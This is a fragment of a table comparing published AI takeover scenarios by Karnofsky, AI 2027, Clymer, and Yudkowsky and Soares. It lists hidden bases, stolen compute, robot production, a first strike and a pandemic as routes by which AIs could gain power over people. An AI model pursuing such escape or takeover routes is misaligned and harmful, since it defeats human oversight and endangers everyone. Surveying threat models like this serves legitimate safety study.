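| Karnofsky | Property that human helpers rent or buy | The helpers, then the AIs | Several hundred million AI copies; no industrial figure | Under 1% at the first headquarters | AIs gain more usable resources than people |
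| AI 2027 | Converted factories and approved zones | People, then robots | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Over 50% by mid-2030 | Robots and weapons that people can't resist |
| Clymer | Hidden bases | The AI, probably with hired workers | The equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, and bases on every major continent | Well under 0.1% | A first strike, then faster rebuilding |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Stolen computing power and robots in a barn | People, who later build androids too | 2,000 graphics chips | Almost zero | A pandemic, then superhuman technology |
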